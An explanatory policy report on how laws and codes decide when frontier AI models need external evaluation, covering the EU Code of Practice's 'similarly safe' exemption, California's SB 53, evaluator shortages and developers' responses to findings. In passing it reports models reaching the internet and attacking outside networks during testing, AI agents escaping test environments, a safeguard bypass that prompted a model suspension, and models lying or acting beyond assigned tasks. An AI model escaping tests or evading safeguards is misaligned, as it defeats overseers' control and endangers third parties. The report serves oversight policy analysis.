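# Materiality thresholds for triggering external evaluation of frontier AI models

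## External evaluation and the parts of a trigger

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer normally tests it before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. In an external evaluation, people independent of the developer test the model or its safeguards. There are too few qualified outsiders to examine every version of every frontier model in depth, so laws, codes of practice and company policies often reserve external evaluation for models that add a "substantial", "material" or "significant" amount of risk. That amount is called a materiality threshold, and the whole condition that makes an evaluation due is called a trigger.

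### Testing a model and auditing a company

In a typical test, evaluators put questions or scenarios to a model and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or carrying out tasks that nobody assigned. How much evaluators can learn depends on their access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish black-box access (the evaluator sees only outputs) from grey-box access (some view of the model's internal workings) and white-box access (everything, including the trained weights and the training data).

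Evaluators also differ in how independent they are. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, separates first-party evaluation by the developer's own staff, second-party evaluation by contractors, and third-party evaluation by people with neither tie. Much of the pre-release testing that companies call "third-party" is probably second-party work, because the evaluator needs an agreement with the developer to access the model. Developers' own accounts give outsiders a supporting role. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments may confirm a developer's safety claims, add independent methods and supplement its expertise, "where appropriate". That phrase is a trigger of sorts, but it leaves the company to decide when an outside assessment is appropriate.

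An audit, by contrast, examines the company: whether its safety claims are accurate and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. Outsiders currently have no reliable way to judge either, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A developer could pass an audit by following weak rules and still release a dangerous model, or fail one even though its model is harmless. Illinois' SB 315, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), treats audits and evaluations separately. It requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, while for outside assessment of catastrophic risk it requires them to publish a description of their approach. In the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026, technology executives blurred this distinction by pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".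 The distinction matters for triggers because audits of a company can follow an annual schedule, but tests of a model depend on when models are released or changed, and somebody has to decide which new or altered models to test.

### Why evaluators cannot test everything

Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. The best known, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in Berkeley, had 20 employees in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put the number at about 30 in 2026. Philanthropy pays for most of METR's work. METR reports that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them. It also reports that a small part of its income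 comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

More money would not quickly make METR much larger. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has complained of struggling to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes strong interest from candidates and a run of good hires, so the organisation is growing, but demand for its work seems to be growing faster.

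Governments have their own testers. The American office began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a higher budget, about $15 million, because it adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. By Transformer's count, the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the $10 million at about one-eighth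 of the British budget. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write the American centre into law would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs closer to $100 million. The centre can call on other agencies, and a federal taskforce on testing AI for national security had members from more than ten of them by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its assessments, and developers submit models to it voluntarily. Even the better-funded British institute assessed only 30 models in the two years to 2025, according to figures that Hurel and colleagues cite.

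Evaluators are short of time as well as staff. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. New models also appear quickly. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 as an example of an OpenAI frontier model; by the end of September, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra had all been the subject of public argument. A model's risks can also change even if the model doesn't, because it can be used in many products with different tools, filters and users.

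Access is also a hazard in itself. Hurel and colleagues list seven ways in which it can go wrong:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities from what the evaluator sees
- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login credentials
- access that outlasts the evaluation

The dangers are real, although their report had Google's support and developers have an obvious interest in stressing such dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had reached the public internet during testing by the evaluation company Irregular. According to The Record, the companies blamed a misconfigured test environment for the attacks on outside networks that followed. Every extra evaluation carries some risk of this kind, which is a reason to prefer fewer, better ones.

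### Materiality and three separate questions

A difference is material when it is large enough to change what someone ought to decide. Accounting and law use this idea so that people don't have to report or examine trivial differences. When people apply it to AI models, they tend to conflate whether a model is dangerous, whether it is more dangerous than earlier models, and whether outsiders should check it.

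How dangerous a model is, how much more dangerous it is than its predecessor, and whether outsiders have good reason to examine it are separate questions. A new version of a model that is already good at hacking may be very dangerous but no more dangerous than the version it replaces. A small model that has just learned some elementary chemistry is more dangerous than its predecessor but still harmless. Outsiders may have good reason to examine a model because nobody yet knows how dangerous it is, and little reason to re-examine a dangerous one that they examined thoroughly last month.

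An episode from June 2026 shows how easily the questions merge. The US government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) says officials acted because another company had reported a way round the model's safeguards, not because of a systematic evaluation or a finding that Fable posed more risk than other models. GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, met no such order. Sexton is arguing for mandatory vetting and chose an example that supports it. Still, on his account, officials treated Fable as dangerous without establishing whether it was more dangerous than its rivals. CAISI, an outside body, seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, as Transformer reports, but its results seem to have had little influence on what happened.

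Conventional risk management guards against this by setting criteria before the analysis begins. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a process in which an organisation first sets criteria for how significant and how acceptable a risk is, then analyses the risk's likelihood and consequences, and then compares the result with the criteria. (The standards call this last step "risk evaluation", which can be confusing because AI researchers use "evaluation" for the testing that comes before it.) If a rule uses the word "substantial" without supplying criteria, people do the analysis first and argue afterwards about what would have counted as substantial.

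### The six parts of a trigger

The clause "external evaluation is required where a model poses substantial additional risk" is an illustration and doesn't come from a statute, but its wording is common. A trigger like this has six parts, and the clause includes only five of them.

| Part | The question it settles | Words in the sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | More risk than what? | "additional" |
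| Kind of risk | Which harms count? | "risk" |
| Qualifier | How much is enough? | "substantial" |
| Evidence | What shows that the risk is there? | "poses" |
| Decider | Whose judgement counts? | (none) |
| Consequence | What has to happen, and when? | "external evaluation is required" |

Suppose a developer updates its model, and the new version is much better at finding flaws in software but no better at biology. A competitor already sells a model that finds flaws just as well. The update clearly poses "additional" risk compared with the developer's previous version, but perhaps none compared with what an attacker could already buy. The clause does not specify which comparison to make. A drafter could name the baseline, as the European Union's code of practice does when it lets a developer compare a new model with one already assessed.

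"Risk" is just as ambiguous. It might cover hacking alone, a list of catastrophic harms, or a total in which better safeguards against biological misuse offset the new skill at hacking. It might also refer to the model as trained or to the model with its safeguards switched on. In the US, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners faced this last ambiguity when drafting a tool for examining insurers' use of AI, and added the term "residual risk" for what remains after controls (NAIC, 2025). With strong enough safeguards, the updated model could be more capable than the old one but carry less residual risk, and the sample clause would then have opposite results under the two readings.

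The qualifier hides a choice of arithmetic. Imagine that one model raises the yearly chance of some disaster from 0.001% to 0.002%, and another raises the chance of the same disaster from 10% to 11%. The first model has doubled the risk. The second has raised it by only a tenth, but in absolute terms its increase is a thousand times larger. Either could be called "substantial", and a developer free to choose between ratios and differences can often choose its answer as well. (Real estimates are rarely this precise, which widens the choice further.)

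The clause is nearly circular about evidence. It requires an evaluation once a model "poses" the added risk, but finding out whether the model does so is much of what the evaluation is for. A simpler test has to come first, and the clause doesn't specify one. It could be the developer's own results, a standard benchmark, or a forecast from the amount of computing power used. The clause also doesn't specify how certain the finding must be. "Poses" suggests an established fact, while "could pose" would cover a model whose test results were inconclusive. These choices determine how much work the threshold saves, because it saves none if showing that a model falls below it takes as much work as evaluating the model.

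The clause does not specify who decides, which in practice favours the developer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that companies hold the data, logs and model access that evaluation requires, so they largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what becomes public. The insurance regulators' tool also relies on the company's own judgement. When commenters questioned its references to materiality and asked for a definition of "high-risk", the NAIC answered that the insurer's own assessments would drive the process at this stage, and that regulators would ask for information to understand them. With the American testing centre, by contrast, the government decides. CyberScoop describes the centre as one of the White House's key means of determining which models are a "step change" in cyber or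 other capabilities compared with what is available today. This informal test has a rough baseline, but it does not specify how big the step must be or what follows once a model meets the test.

The consequence in the sample clause is less definite than it looks, because "external evaluation" could mean four days of questions put to a finished model or months of work inside the company. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most outside evaluators so far have had no access to developers' live internal systems. A recent exception came in autumn 2026, when Anthropic decided to give six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees. The clause also doesn't require anyone to act on the findings, and it sets no date for the evaluation, so a developer could release the model first and commission the evaluation later.

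### What developers do with the findings

The last of these gaps has the most systematic evidence. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. It classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer, meaning a concrete measure, such as a changed model, new safeguard or access restriction, that the developer explicitly linked to the finding. Of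 the 211 adverse findings, 40 were taken up in public policy, only one of them through binding action.

These numbers are a minimum estimate of how much evaluations change. A company that quietly repaired a flaw, or repaired it without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded, and findings delivered privately before a release may never appear in a published report. Some outside work visibly reaches developers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. Even so, 25 documented responses to 179 significant findings is a poor result, given how scarce external evaluation is. The Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that AI needs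 similar formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up.

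## The European Union's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Unlike the sample clause, the European Union's trigger makes external evaluation the default, and a developer has to justify going without it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out this rule in its safety and security chapter, along with an exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model.

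The Code describes how developers can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't listed as a signatory. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which currently means models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

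### The default and its two exceptions

Under Appendix 3.5, a developer must have qualified independent outsiders, as well as its own staff, evaluate a model. Independent evaluators don't depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer doesn't control their conclusions. They need expertise in the risk at issue, experience testing models and sound information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. For most risks and methods, an appropriate period is at least 20 business days, five times as long as SecureBio had with Astra.

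The duty applies to each risk separately. Every developer must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Developers must also consider any other systemic risks they identify. A model could therefore need outside testers for biological weapons but not for manipulation.

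Under the Code, a developer may skip external evaluation only if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question, or if the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still can't appoint anyone, it may go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how large that allowance should be.

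A call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, takes eight weeks. Kasten told NPR that developers commonly gave outsiders 10 to 14 days' notice of a release. That is too little time for either step. Because evaluators are scarce, good-faith searches for them could also fail fairly often.

### What counts as a safe reference model

The exemption depends on a comparison, and Appendix 2.1 limits what a developer may use as the baseline. A model qualifies as a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

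1. It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or the developer has put it through a full risk assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the trained weights.
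3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The second condition rules out most rival products as baselines, because a developer can't see inside a competitor's closed model. So a new model that is more dangerous than its predecessor isn't exempt just because a competitor already sells an equally dangerous one.

The first condition doesn't guarantee that an outsider has examined the reference model. A model from before July 2025 meets it by date alone. The date rule matters less each year, since few new frontier models will score as low as one from early 2025, though small models still might. A later model meets the condition even if the developer searched for an evaluator and found none.

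It is also unclear whether an exempted model can serve as the reference for the next one. The word "full" suggests that it cannot, since an exempted model skips parts of the assessment, but Samwald and colleagues did not explicitly rule it out. If it is allowed, a developer could release a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the one before, and the last could be far more dangerous than the only one that outsiders tested. The drafters could have prevented this by requiring that independent evaluators have examined the reference model.

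A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

### Three tests for the new model

Once the developer has a reference model, it compares the new model with that model in three ways under Appendix 2.2. It compares individual versions, so a version with web access and one without are separate candidates.

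The developer first works out how the new model could cause the harm in question. The model qualifies for the exemption only if the developer does not reasonably foresee any risk scenario "materially different" from those of the reference model. A model that helps to write malicious software slightly faster than its predecessor has much the same scenario. If it can also choose targets and carry out the attack by itself, the scenario is probably different, but many cases fall in between.

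The next test uses lightweight benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that are quick to run. The new model's scores must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". This is nearly a bright-line rule, but the appendix then lets the developer disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that produce "no material increase" in the systemic risk. This allowance has the same circularity as the sample clause, because the developer needs to know how a gain in capability affects risk before using it. Benchmarks can also be so easy that both models answer almost everything correctly, in which case their scores will be nearly equal even if one model is much more capable. The Code partly addresses this by requiring benchmarks that are at least state of the art.

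The last test covers what the benchmarks may miss. There must be no known difference in design, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a "material increase" in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has "materially increased". Because the first condition covers only known differences, a developer that has looked less closely for them may find the test easier to pass.

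| Test | Qualifier | What the developer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | "materially different" | Whether a new route to harm is a new scenario or a variant of an old one |
| Benchmark scores | "negligible" | How much measurement error still counts as a tie |
| Benchmark scores | "minor" | How much more capable the model can be before the gain counts |
| Benchmark scores | "material" | Whether the gain makes harm more likely or more severe |
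| Known differences | "material" | Whether a change in design, tools or safeguards foreseeably raises the risk |
| Other grounds | "materially" | Whether any remaining evidence is strong enough to defeat the exemption |

The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art" but not "material", "minor" or "negligible", though other provisions give some help with doubtful cases. Developers must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information. The recitals call for interpreting the chapter in a way that serves the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and they endorse the precautionary principle for risks on which the science is incomplete. A developer that stretched "minor" to cover a large gain would have trouble defending this to the AI Office. Moderate gains are harder to classify, and competent people could disagree about them.

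### What else the exemption removes

A developer that uses the exemption avoids three duties in addition to external testing before release. It would normally have to give independent evaluators free access after release to the model's most capable version, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It would have to publish a summary of its safety report on the model if needed to assess or reduce the risks. And if the model was among the developer's most capable, it would have to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) lifts all three duties for similarly safe models, although the six-monthly update lapses only if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified.

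A developer can use the exemption without prior approval. In its report on the model, it must justify its choice of reference model and its claim that the new model is similarly safe. The report is normally due at the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. But if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must state whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead, but it need not include this justification. The model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office learns why it was not externally tested.

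### What reopens an assessment

A model that qualified for the exemption at release can change afterwards. Three measures in the Code deal with such changes, and two of them, Measures 1.2 and 7.6, can trigger external evaluation.

Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests throughout a model's life. The developer sets the trigger points in advance, and these are mostly bright lines, such as dates, amounts of training compute, stages of development, wider access for users, new tools, or more inference compute (the computing power a model uses to produce its answers). The lighter tests can be automated and need not meet the standards of Appendix 3, so they don't have to involve outsiders. Depending on the results, the developer may have to widen its assessment or carry out a full one. The model evaluations in a full assessment must follow Appendix 3, so the duty to involve outsiders would then apply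 again.

Measure 1.3 concerns the developer's safety framework, its written policy for managing systemic risk. The developer must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the framework or the developer's adherence to it. A material change in a model's capabilities or a material weakening of its safeguards could be such a ground. The review is closer to a self-audit than to a test, so the developer can respond to a material change in a model without any outsider examining the model.

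Measure 7.6 is a more direct route back to outside evaluation. The developer must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". The grounds include:

- material changes in the model's abilities, tendencies or tools
- material changes in how people use it or build it into products
- serious incidents or near misses involving it or a similar model
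- developments that cast material doubt on the earlier tests

Every update under this measure requires a full risk assessment and triggers the duty to involve outsiders. A developer that deliberately changes a model already on the market must finish the assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it.

External evaluators may still not assess the changed model, because the developer need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that remain appropriate and can claim the exemption again if the changed model passes the comparison with a reference model. The developer therefore makes two judgements of materiality, one about whether the change undermines its earlier reasoning and another about whether the changed model is riskier than the reference model.

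### An invented example

Suppose a company releases a large model called Heron in January, after a full assessment in which outsiders tested its hacking abilities with and without tools. In March the company wants to release Wren, a smaller model that is also above the compute threshold. It claims the exemption for cyberattacks, but it can't claim it for manipulation because it designed Wren as a companion for long personal conversations. That use creates a materially different risk scenario, so outsiders have to test Wren for manipulation.

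In June the company gives Wren a web browser and a place to run code, and lets it use ten times as much computing power on each task. The table shows the percentage of problems that each version solves on three cyber benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Heron without tools | Heron with tools | Wren in March | Wren in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 75 | 55 | 68 |
| B | 48 | 66 | 41 | 57 |
| C | 71 | 84 | 72 | 80 |

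In March, Wren scores lower than Heron without tools on A and B but one point higher on C. If C has 500 problems, the standard error of a score of about 71% is the square root of 0.71 × 0.29 ÷ 500, or roughly two percentage points. A one-point difference is well within that, so the company can fairly call it a tie under one sentence of the Code's Appendix 2.2. But the same error means that Wren could be several points better, and another sentence of the appendix requires a safety margin for measurement errors. A larger benchmark would reduce this conflict, though getting the standard error down to half a point would require more than 8,000 problems.

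The June update is a harder case. If the company has set trigger points for new tools and inference compute, it runs its lighter tests and sees gains of 13, 16 and 8 points. Additional tools and more inference compute are both among the Code's own examples of how a model can change materially, so the company would struggle to argue that Measure 7.6 doesn't apply. It must complete a full assessment before releasing the update, with outside evaluators unless Wren qualifies for the exemption again. (Adding tools uses hardly any training compute, so a rule like the Commission's one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's model would not pick this up.)

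Whether Wren qualifies now depends on which version of Heron the company chooses as its reference. On every benchmark, Wren in June scores higher than Heron without tools and lower than Heron with tools. The company will naturally choose the version with tools, and the Code seems to permit this, since that version has also gone through a full assessment. Wren then passes the benchmark test. But Wren is much cheaper to run, so an attacker with a fixed budget could use many more copies of it against many more targets. This may be a materially different scenario, and the benchmark scores don't measure it. If the company decides the scenario is not materially different, no outsider tests Wren's hacking abilities in June.

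The company might also conclude at the outset that the update was too small to undermine its earlier reasoning. It would then write no new report, and the AI Office would have nothing to review. The six-monthly updates wouldn't cover Wren either, because they include only a company's most capable models, and Heron is more capable.

### How the duty changed during drafting

Independent experts wrote the Code in several drafts between late 2024 and July 2025. External testing was in it from the beginning, as The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported. Industry groups objected, and their submissions in early 2025 made four main requests:

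- The Code should treat external assessment as voluntary, since the AI Act allows either internal or external testing.
- It should drop detailed credentials for the members of evaluation teams.
- After release, it should accept ordinary outside research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) in place of largely unrestricted access for evaluators.
- It should confine its demands to models and leave out the products built on them.

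The request for voluntary assessment had some basis in law. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to evaluate and adversarially test their models, but it doesn't mention outsiders, and recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing". But the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That goes further than the Code, which exempts some very capable models.

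Brundage, writing from outside government, judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that large companies could mostly comply with the draft's most intensive requirements, though he had other criticisms. The introduction to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said earlier feedback had led to "substantial changes" and invited more.

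The final text gave industry part of what it wanted. It makes external evaluation the default for developers that sign, with exceptions for similarly safe models and for failed searches for evaluators. It keeps the credentials for evaluation teams, such as a doctorate or three years' relevant work, but only as "indicative" ones. It suggests bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release, but they do not replace evaluators' access to the model. The chapter applies to models rather than products, but developers still have to consider the systems and software that a model may be built into.

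The exemption for similarly safe or safer models addresses a reasonable complaint about burden, since repeating a full external evaluation for a weaker version of a tested model would waste scarce expertise. But the developer decides whether its model qualifies, and it has an interest in finding that it does.

### The AI Office's power to evaluate models itself

Under the AI Act, regulators can examine a model even if its developer has claimed the exemption. The Commission can formally request information from the developer under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Office can also use Article 92 to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, an advisory body of independent experts.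 The panel can issue this alert under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

Unlike the Code's trigger, this one doesn't require a comparison, so the panel can raise an alert about a dangerous model even if it is no worse than its predecessor. It also doesn't depend on the developer's view of what is material. But somebody outside the company has to suspect a problem first, and the exemption reduces what outsiders can see.

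The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more, and it can tell the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The regulation also has its own materiality test. After closing a case that could have led to a fine, the Commission may reopen it if the model's systemic risks change considerably (*erheblich* in the German text).

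The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer concerned, or with another developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it could shrink an already small pool of experts, because developers have often recently hired the best-qualified organisations.

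The AI Office has separately been working out who should count as a qualified evaluator when a developer hires one. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on the subject, which would not cover experts the Commission itself appoints. The Office presented its proposal on 15 July to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and their managerial, financial and operational independence. Participants received the proposal well but raised questions and concerns, and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The Office describes its position as provisional.

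A scoring system would make the failed-search exception less open to abuse, because a developer would find it harder to claim that no suitable evaluator existed if the Office had rated several highly. It would not clarify what "material" or "minor" means in the similarly-safe exemption.

The Office is also considering deeper access. In November 2026 it announced a workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders have employee-like access to a company over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks, among other things, whether such evaluations should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term. A continuous evaluation would not need a materiality test to trigger it.

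### Enforcement by late 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, a year after they began to apply to developers. During that year, according to the Commission, the AI Office received information and held technical discussions with developers. It could access their models only if they volunteered it. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no such offer.

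The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it first used them later that month. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had demanded information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright. The safety questions covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq. Virkkunen said the questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission enclosed guidelines on how external evaluation should work. Virkkunen said that evaluating the newest models takes a high level of expertise and enough time.

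etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself. Fines under the Act can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*, and in extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

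On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This is a problem for an exemption that relies on developers to notice and report material changes in their own models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work. By the end of the month, there was no public sign that the Office had begun an evaluation under Article 92.

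## "Material" and "substantial" in American frontier AI laws

The European code makes outside testing the default and lets developers justify exceptions. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, but none requires outside testing, however dangerous the model is. The words "material" and "substantial" appear throughout these laws, where they determine what a developer has to publish or report.

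California passed its law first, and the other two states copied much of the wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it.

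SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk", "deploy" and even "property", but not "material" or "substantially". The table shows the main provisions that depend on these words.

| Wording | Where it appears | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| "foreseeable and material risk" | Definition of catastrophic risk | Nothing directly, but it sets which risks a framework must address |
| "substantially modified" | Rule on new versions of a model | A public transparency report, no later than release |
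| "materially increased" | Definition of a critical safety incident | A report to the state within 15 days |
| "material modification" | Rule on changes to a framework | Publication of the new framework, with reasons, within 30 days |
| "materially false or misleading" | Ban on false statements about risk | For large developers, a civil penalty of up to $1 million |

### How likely a catastrophe must be

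SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

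The legislature set numerical thresholds for how severe the disaster must be, but described the required likelihood only as "material". Suppose one model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and another has a 1-in-100 chance of contributing to one that kills 60. The first model's expected toll is higher, at 1 death a year compared with 0.6, but the second disaster is a hundred times more likely. A developer that takes "material" to mean "reasonably likely" might count only the second risk, while one that weighs likelihood against severity would worry more about the first. The law doesn't rule out either reading. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly referred to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which sounds like a lower threshold but is hardly more precise.

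The definition includes a partial baseline by excluding risks from information that anyone can already find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model". Textbooks therefore count towards the baseline but other companies' chatbots don't, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one. The exclusion covers only information, so it provides no baseline for judging a model's actions, such as breaking into a network.

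Drafting changes also altered which harms count. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, the draft covered models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The enacted definition covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A model that finds software flaws for a human hacker, who then plans and directs the attack, therefore seems to fall outside it. (On deaths the definition became broader, since the July draft required more than 100.)

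The definition determines what a large developer's framework must cover, but it doesn't trigger any duty by itself. The developer needs a framework whether or not any of its models poses a catastrophic risk. If the developer has assessed the risks from internal use of its models, the definition also determines which of those assessments it must summarise for the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

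In the July draft, the word "material" would also have affected which models a safety protocol covered. Developers would have had to explain how, if at all, they excluded models from their protocols because those models "do not pose material catastrophic risks". A developer could therefore have excluded a model by judging its risk immaterial. The enacted law replaced that judgement with a training compute threshold that defines frontier models, and it applies the framework to all of a large developer's frontier models.

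### When a modified model needs a new report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Smaller developers have to report little more than the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

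SB 53's nearest equivalent to the EU's rules on changed models is its requirement to report on "substantially modified" models. The legislature left the definition of that term to the companies. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but they don't have to publish any criteria.

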